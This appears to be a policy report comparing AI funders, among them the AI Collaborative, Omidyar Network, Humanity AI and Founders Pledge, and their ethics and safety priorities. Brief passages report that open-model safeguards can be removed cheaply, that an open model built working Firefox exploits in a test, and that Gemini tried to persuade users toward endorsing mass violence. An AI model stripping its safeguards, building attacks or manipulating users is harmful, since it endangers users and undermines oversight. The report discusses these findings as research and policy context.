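A company that offers its model only as an online service can block someone who misuses it, but it can't do so once people have downloaded the weights. The House committees put the cost of removing an open model's safeguards at a few thousand dollars of computing.

Firefox's developers publish the code for a security fix before the updated browser reaches users. In a controlled test by Epoch AI, GLM 5.3 used these fixes to find the flaws and produced working attacks on six versions of the browser, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. By September 2026, according to an American AI company that the committees cite, Zhipu's newest open model could build attacks about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had held back five months earlier.

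Nathan Lambert, who is sympathetic to open models, writes about them and has worked on building them, had second thoughts about their cyber risks after a wave of serious software vulnerabilities in October 2026. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) still saw the hard-pressed response teams as a sign that the system was working.

Tisné's essay does not discuss misuse. His plan lets governments decide which parts of the stack should be open, so it could allow limits on the most dangerous models. A device that answers farmers' questions in Indian languages poses little risk of misuse. But the closer open models come to the frontier, the more the plan needs a rule about what to release, and he doesn't offer one.

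### What accountability covers, and what it omits

Tisné told Kahn that Current AI would support accountability through transparency, audits of models and datasets, and public engagement. Transparency lets outsiders see how developers built a system and who uses it. An audit examines whether the system works as its developers claim and whom it harms. Public engagement includes the kind of participatory work that the AI Collaborative funded at Connected by Data.

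All three produce information or advice that someone else has to act on. Suppose an auditor finds that a company's hiring system unfairly rejects older applicants. Publishing the result may embarrass the company into fixing it. Liability law could make the company compensate the applicants, and under a licensing system a regulator could suspend the product. Neither liability nor licensing appears in Tisné's essay or in Kahn's account of the interview.

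That does not mean he opposes them. Kahn was reporting what a grantmaker planned to fund, and a grantmaker can pay for an audit but cannot impose legal liability. The AI Collaborative's original purpose was to help regulate AI. Tisné has also helped set up more combative groups, including the AI Now Institute, according to *Window of Opportunity* (2026), the Centre for Communication Governance's notes to a podcast in which he discussed methods of accountability.

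Birhane would go further, with independent audits and public databases of AI failures, but also lawsuits, unions and tools that help people refuse AI systems. She welcomed the summit's attention to public-interest AI but criticised it for overlooking market concentration and corporate power. Tisné's attack on technology monopolies in his later essay addresses part of that criticism, but his main remedy is still to build alternatives. Birhane doubts that giving the public more AI will correct an imbalance of power.

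### How Omidyar Network's remedies compare

Omidyar Network shares Tisné's concern about concentrated power but relies more on law. Its paper *Bending Generative AI's Trajectory Toward a Responsible Tech Future* calls on government and industry to set up accountability systems that prevent severe harm, establish liability and give injured people a remedy. Unusually for a billionaire's philanthropy, Omidyar Network opposes concentrating decisions about technology in the hands of "corporations, governments, or the wealthy".

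On its policy page, Omidyar Network supports enforcing antitrust law against monopolies that block rivals, and reforming outdated laws in the United States and Europe. It also wants stronger protection for workers whose employers use AI to monitor or manage them, and it wants governments to own and control AI infrastructure.

The two organisations overlap on open technology and data. Omidyar Network has supported third-party audits and open-source models, and the Digital Public Goods Alliance records its plans to fund open training datasets and develop licences for sharing data responsibly. But Omidyar Network wants wider access to computing power, which Tisné considers a distraction for most public uses.

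Competition law could protect what Tisné wants to build. Brookings' *From open internet to open intelligence* (2026) describes how large technology companies benefited from the open internet and then built closed platforms on top of it. The same could happen with AI. If models become cheap and interchangeable, as Tisné expects, a company could still gain power by controlling the cloud services they run on or the applications people use to access them.

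Tisné praises Britain's open banking system as an example of a state opening a market. The system lets customers share their account data with other firms, and it became widespread because the competition authority ordered the nine largest banks to take part. Open alternatives in turn help competition regulators, because breaking a company's hold on a market achieves more when customers have something else to switch to.

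The two approaches could conflict over liability. If a hospital adapts an open model and the result harms a patient, the law has to divide responsibility between the hospital and the original developer. Strict liability for the developer might make volunteers and universities stop releasing models, while a large company could buy insurance. Exempting open developers would protect them but could leave the patient able to sue only the hospital. Neither Tisné's essay nor Omidyar Network's published positions settle this.

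Their political aims also differ. Omidyar Network presents competition policy as a way for America to keep its "global leadership in technology", and it works with smaller firms that want American innovation to win the AI race. Tisné wants other countries to depend less on America. Both can support open models and public datasets, but they could disagree if the US government restricted exports of chips or models to the middle powers that Tisné hopes to unite.

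## How does it fit with other Omidyar money, funder coalitions and AI safety funders?

The AI Collaborative is one of several Omidyar bodies that fund work on AI. Another, Omidyar Network, has published more about its spending than the Collaborative has. When it announced its $30 million programme on generative AI in December 2023, it named some of the first recipients and described what each would do.

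| Recipient | Work that Omidyar Network agreed to fund |
|---|---|
| Humane Intelligence | Expanding its audits and tests of AI systems, and developing methods that others can use |
| Collective Intelligence Project | "Alignment assemblies", forums where members of the public discuss how to govern AI |
| AI Now Institute | Policy research on oversight and on concentrated power in the technology industry |
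| Economic Security Project Action, with the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator | Proposals for governing AI, including public alternatives to commercial systems |
| AFL-CIO Technology Institute | Helping workers tell Congress and state legislatures how AI affects them |
| Private venture capital funds | Backing companies that use AI for medical diagnosis, chip design, batteries and small-business analytics |

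Omidyar Network did not publish the size of each grant or investment, so outsiders can't tell how much went to groups that want to restrain the industry and how much went to funds that invest in it.

Omidyar Network commissioned focus groups in the autumn of 2023 to help it choose projects. Axios reported that the groups advised putting immediate harms such as racial bias and deepfakes ahead of existential risk, the possibility that AI could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its future. Focus groups can show what worries people, but they are a poor way to estimate the chance of a catastrophe that has never happened. AI systems were also far weaker in 2023 than they are now.

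The AI Collaborative has no known grants to any of these recipients. The closest link is that Tisné helped set up AI Now.

Michele Jawando, who took over Omidyar Network in April 2026, was a senior vice president when the programme began. Omidyar Network's most visible AI work under Jawando is Humanity AI, a coalition of American foundations that the network co-chairs. When the coalition launched, Cheddar reported Jawando's objection that the industry mostly offers people efficiency, when they want to flourish.

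### A shared grantee in Europe

Luminate and the AI Collaborative have one documented grantee in common, the European AI & Society Fund, a pooled fund that supports civil society groups working on AI across Europe. Luminate gave it $1 million in about 2024, as a new EU political term began. According to the fund's *Luminate provides $1 million to grow our work*, the grant was meant to help it support more organisations and strengthen the voice of people whom algorithms might discriminate against or exclude.

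The AI Collaborative's support for the European AI & Society Fund became public when the fund announced that it had raised €10 million in 18 months. The fund's *18 funding partners pledge €10million to redirect AI* quotes Fanny Hidvégi, the AI Collaborative's policy director, as saying that the Collaborative is proud to support the fund. Hidvégi is the second known member of the Collaborative's staff, after Tisné, who came from Luminate.

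The fund does not say how much the AI Collaborative gave. The 18 partners did not contribute equally. The Dutch lottery foundation Postcode Loterij gave €1 million, while an equal split would have been about €556,000 each. The partners make up the fund's steering committee, according to the European AI & Society Fund's *Our funding partners*, so the AI Collaborative probably has a say in its strategy.

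This grant shows a more combative side of the AI Collaborative than Tisné's writing does. The European AI & Society Fund has supported groups including Homo Digitalis, which challenged AI surveillance at Greece's borders, and Novi Sindikat, which organised Croatian unions to win employee status for gig workers. The fund has also given €2 million to 15 projects that try to hold people accountable for harm from AI, and paid eight research teams to investigate market power in the industry.

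The European fund goes beyond the accountability measures that Tisné planned for Current AI, because it also pays for lawsuits and work on enforcing the EU's AI Act. The partners pool their money, so nobody can trace the AI Collaborative's share to a particular lawsuit, and some of this work may have begun before the AI Collaborative joined.

Democracy Fund's documented role in AI funding is much smaller. It joined a coalition of ten foundations in November 2023, but the coalition's announcements do not list any particular grant from Democracy Fund or show a connection between it and the AI Collaborative.

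### The $200 million initiative of 2023

Vice President Harris announced the coalition alongside the foundations. Besides Democracy Fund and Omidyar Network, its members were the Ford, MacArthur, Packard, Kapor, Mozilla, Heising-Simons and Open Society foundations and the Wallace Global Fund. They agreed on five aims: protecting democracy and rights, using AI for public benefit, strengthening workers' position, making AI companies more accountable, and supporting international rules.

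The foundations practised aligned grantmaking, in which each keeps its own budget and coordinates with the others. They also planned to meet during 2024 to review progress.

The foundations did not say how much of the $200 million was new, so the total is a poor measure of what the coalition added. Omidyar Network's *Philanthropies launch new initiative to ensure AI advances the public interest* (2023) describes the members as "collectively contributing" more than that sum, which sounds like a new commitment. But Open Society Foundations said that they already had $200 million invested in the field. Some of the spending probably was new, since Axios treated Omidyar Network's $30 million as the first money to go out under the initiative.

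### Humanity AI

In October 2025, ten foundations launched Humanity AI, a five-year, $500 million commitment co-chaired by Omidyar Network and MacArthur. Six of the ten had belonged to the 2023 group: Ford, Kapor, MacArthur, Mozilla, Omidyar Network and Packard. Doris Duke, Lumina, Mellon and Siegel were new. Democracy Fund, Heising-Simons, Open Society and Wallace, which had also belonged to the 2023 group, were not founders of Humanity AI.

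Humanity AI also has different priorities from the earlier coalition. The MacArthur Foundation lists them as democracy, education, humanities and culture, labour and the economy, and security. International rules are no longer among them, and Humanity AI supports work based in the United States. That may explain why the AI Collaborative is not a founder, since the Collaborative's best-documented projects are in Europe and India or span several countries.

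The AI Collaborative could have joined Humanity AI later. By July 2026, Omidyar Network's *Beth Goldberg, Leader in Public Interest Technology and Civil Society* (2026) mentioned a "growing number" of funding partners without naming the new ones. Humanity AI's job advertisement *Executive Director* says a wider group of funders takes part alongside the steering committee. However, Humanity AI (2026) listed the same ten founding partners in September, and no document shows a role for the AI Collaborative.

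Humanity AI's members make aligned grants from their own budgets, and Rockefeller Philanthropy Advisors manages a separate pooled fund (Omidyar Network, *Humanity AI launches $500 million commitment to mobilize civil society*, 2025). The MacArthur Foundation, for example, has announced $10 million in aligned grants. The Packard Foundation lists a $2.3 million grant "for Humanity AI", which probably went towards the pooled fund or its running costs.

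The $500 million is therefore not held in one account. A member qualifies by making grants in at least one of the five priority areas, and a foundation such as Lumina, which already specialises in education, could do that without changing its grantmaking very much. The founders have called the money new investment, but they haven't published how much each will give or how much will go through the pool.

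### The first pooled grants

Humanity AI announced more than $18 million in its first pooled grants in May 2026, but it had chosen recipients for only $8 million of that. The Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* lists ten organisations that received $500,000 each. Another $3 million went to AI Civics, a programme in which the research institute Data & Society will bring communities together in libraries to discuss AI. The other $10 million was for an open call that had not yet started.

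Ford counted 12 recipient organisations but listed only 11, the ten plus Data & Society. The twelfth is probably the Digital Public Library of America, which Omidyar Network's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* (2026) describes as the "anchor partner" in AI Civics. Omidyar Network's version of the release omits the count of 12.

AI Now was among the ten, so it has received money both from Omidyar Network and from a fund that Omidyar Network co-chairs. The Pulitzer Center, which supports reporters covering AI, and the Distributed AI Research Institute, which works with communities, also received grants. So did Partnership on AI, where Tisné is a board member, though there is no sign that he had any part in the award. Partnership on AI (2026) said its current work includes ways to assess AI agents early in their development and to give workers more influence over AI.

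Humanity AI's *Open Call for Proposals* opened in September and closed on 21 October. It offers grants of $75,000 to $1 million to community-led American projects. It gives priority to open models over closed ones, as Tisné would, and it will fund communities to challenge AI systems they do not want. Projects must concern education, work or culture. Democracy and security, the two priorities closest to the AI Collaborative's original purpose and to AI safety, are not eligible in this round.

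Humanity AI made $8 million in pooled grants within seven months of its launch, while Current AI made $3.2 million in grants in its first sixteen months. Humanity AI's pooled grants amount to only 1.6% of its $500 million, not counting anything its members have given separately.

### AI ethics and AI safety

Most of this money goes to AI ethics, which covers harms AI already causes, people's rights, and corporate power. Other funders concentrate on AI safety, in the narrower sense of preventing AI from escaping human control or helping someone cause a catastrophe. The two groups have often competed for attention, and Omidyar Network took a side in 2023 when it put immediate harms first.

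The case for AI ethics begins with people who need help now. If a government's automated system wrongly cuts off someone's benefits, a journalist can find out why and a court can order the government to fix it. The funder can then see whether its grant worked. The same journalists, lawyers and regulators will also be useful if AI becomes more dangerous, because they will have practice getting answers from companies and governments.

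Some ethics funders also suspect that talk of catastrophe benefits AI companies. The European AI & Society Fund points out that Anthropic's valuation soared while it warned that its Mythos model could upend economies and national security. This is a good reason to check such warnings, but a company can profit from a warning that is true. Ho's review partly supported the Mythos warning.

Safety funders answer that some harms, such as a pandemic that began with an engineered virus, are too large to leave until afterwards, because a court can't undo them the way it can restore someone's benefits. Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) adds that governments are starting to test advanced models with small teams that lack good methods, so a modest grant to outside experts could improve the safety checks on models that millions of people use.

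Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on giving, made five such grants in those six months, totaling about $1.16 million. The largest, $500,000, went to FAR.AI for tests of whether models manipulate people. FAR.AI had found that Google's Gemini would try to persuade users to endorse mass violence, even though it refused to endorse such violence itself when asked directly. Google then built its own tests and cut the model's compliance on those topics by more than 50 percentage points.

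That result is unusually easy to measure. If a safety grant prevents a disaster, there may be nothing to measure, so funders have to rely more on judgement about what might have happened without it. This weakness also applies to most other spending on rare disasters, including pandemic preparation.

Founders Pledge is a small funder, so its total does not show how much safety funders spend overall. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is much larger and has long been a leading funder of AI safety. In 2026 it offered $10 million to $30 million for projects on health and economic outcomes in a world that AI may transform, according to a fundsforNGOs notice to applicants. That call is at least as large as Humanity AI's, but it is for global health and wellbeing, so it is weak evidence of Coefficient Giving's safety budget.

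### Where the two sides meet

The division is less sharp among grantees. The Collective Intelligence Project, which Omidyar Network funded to run public assemblies, develops ways for large numbers of people to influence AI. Its *2024 Annual Report* thanks Ford and "The Omidyar Foundation", with a link to Omidyar Network's website. It also thanks the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Future of Life Institute, both known for their concern about catastrophic risks.

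Both ethics and safety funders have reasons to pay for the project's work. In a pilot with 1,200 people in 68 countries, at least three quarters were willing to give up significant benefits, including medical advances, to prevent a single actor from dominating AI. An ethics funder can read this as support for democracy and competition, while a safety funder may worry that whoever controls a very powerful system could seize power permanently. The project also helped found the teams on societal impacts and democracy at the UK's AI Safety Institute, so it has worked on both kinds of problem. The report gives no amounts, so one side may have paid far more than the other.

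Both kinds of funder also support work on the EU's AI Act. The European AI & Society Fund pays rights groups to make sure the technical standards under the Act respect fundamental rights. Founders Pledge pays researchers to develop manipulation tests that the EU's AI Office can use to enforce the Act against developers of advanced models. Both funders need the Act to survive pressure for deregulation.

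Omidyar Network has moved closer to the safety side since 2023. In March 2026 the Future of Life Institute published *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which sets out 33 principles for AI, including human control and limits on concentrated power. *“This is What it Means to be Pro-Human” Declares Broad Coalition* (Hardin, 2026) lists Mike Kubzansky, then head of Omidyar Network, among the individual supporters. The organisations behind the declaration include the AFL-CIO Tech Institute and the Economic Security Project, both from the Omidyar side, as well as ControlAI and Pause AI, which campaign against the development of AI that humans could not control.

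Omidyar Network has since gone beyond signing a declaration and now helps steer the Pro-Human AI Coalition. More than 50 organisations launched the coalition on 15 September 2026, according to Project Liberty's *50+ Leading Organizations Launch Coalition for Pro-Human AI* (2026). The coalition lists Omidyar Network on its five-member steering committee, together with the Future of Life Institute and Mila, a Canadian AI research institute. The coalition's members plan to coordinate policy work and design a "safe, open, and fair" AI stack. They have not announced a shared grant budget, so the coalition is evidence of cooperation more than of a change in what Omidyar Network funds.

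### Where the AI Collaborative stands

The AI Collaborative belongs mainly with the ethics funders, judging by what it is known to support. Its grant to Connected by Data paid for work on public participation, and the European AI & Society Fund works on rights and corporate power. ROOST's tools are for online safety rather than the risk of losing control of AI. The AI Collaborative has no documented grants for research on loss of control or catastrophic misuse, but few of its grants are public, so it may have made some.

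The AI Collaborative has more in common with safety funders on the role of middle powers. In autumn 2026 the Astralis Foundation, with Macroscopic Ventures, offered about $10 million through *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* for work on how countries other than the United States and China can help make AI safe. Most grants were to be between $100,000 and $2 million. Tisné wants many of the same countries to cooperate, and the Pro-Human AI Coalition also has a programme for them.

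Their plans for these countries differ, though. Astralis wants middle powers to use their place in the chip supply chain, and their independence as evaluators, to influence how the leading countries develop AI. Tisné wants them to share open models and data so that they depend less on the leading countries. A government could do both, but it would face a hard choice if its evaluators found that the next version of a shared open model could help people build biological weapons. Withholding the weights would reduce that risk but leave the partners dependent on whoever controlled access.
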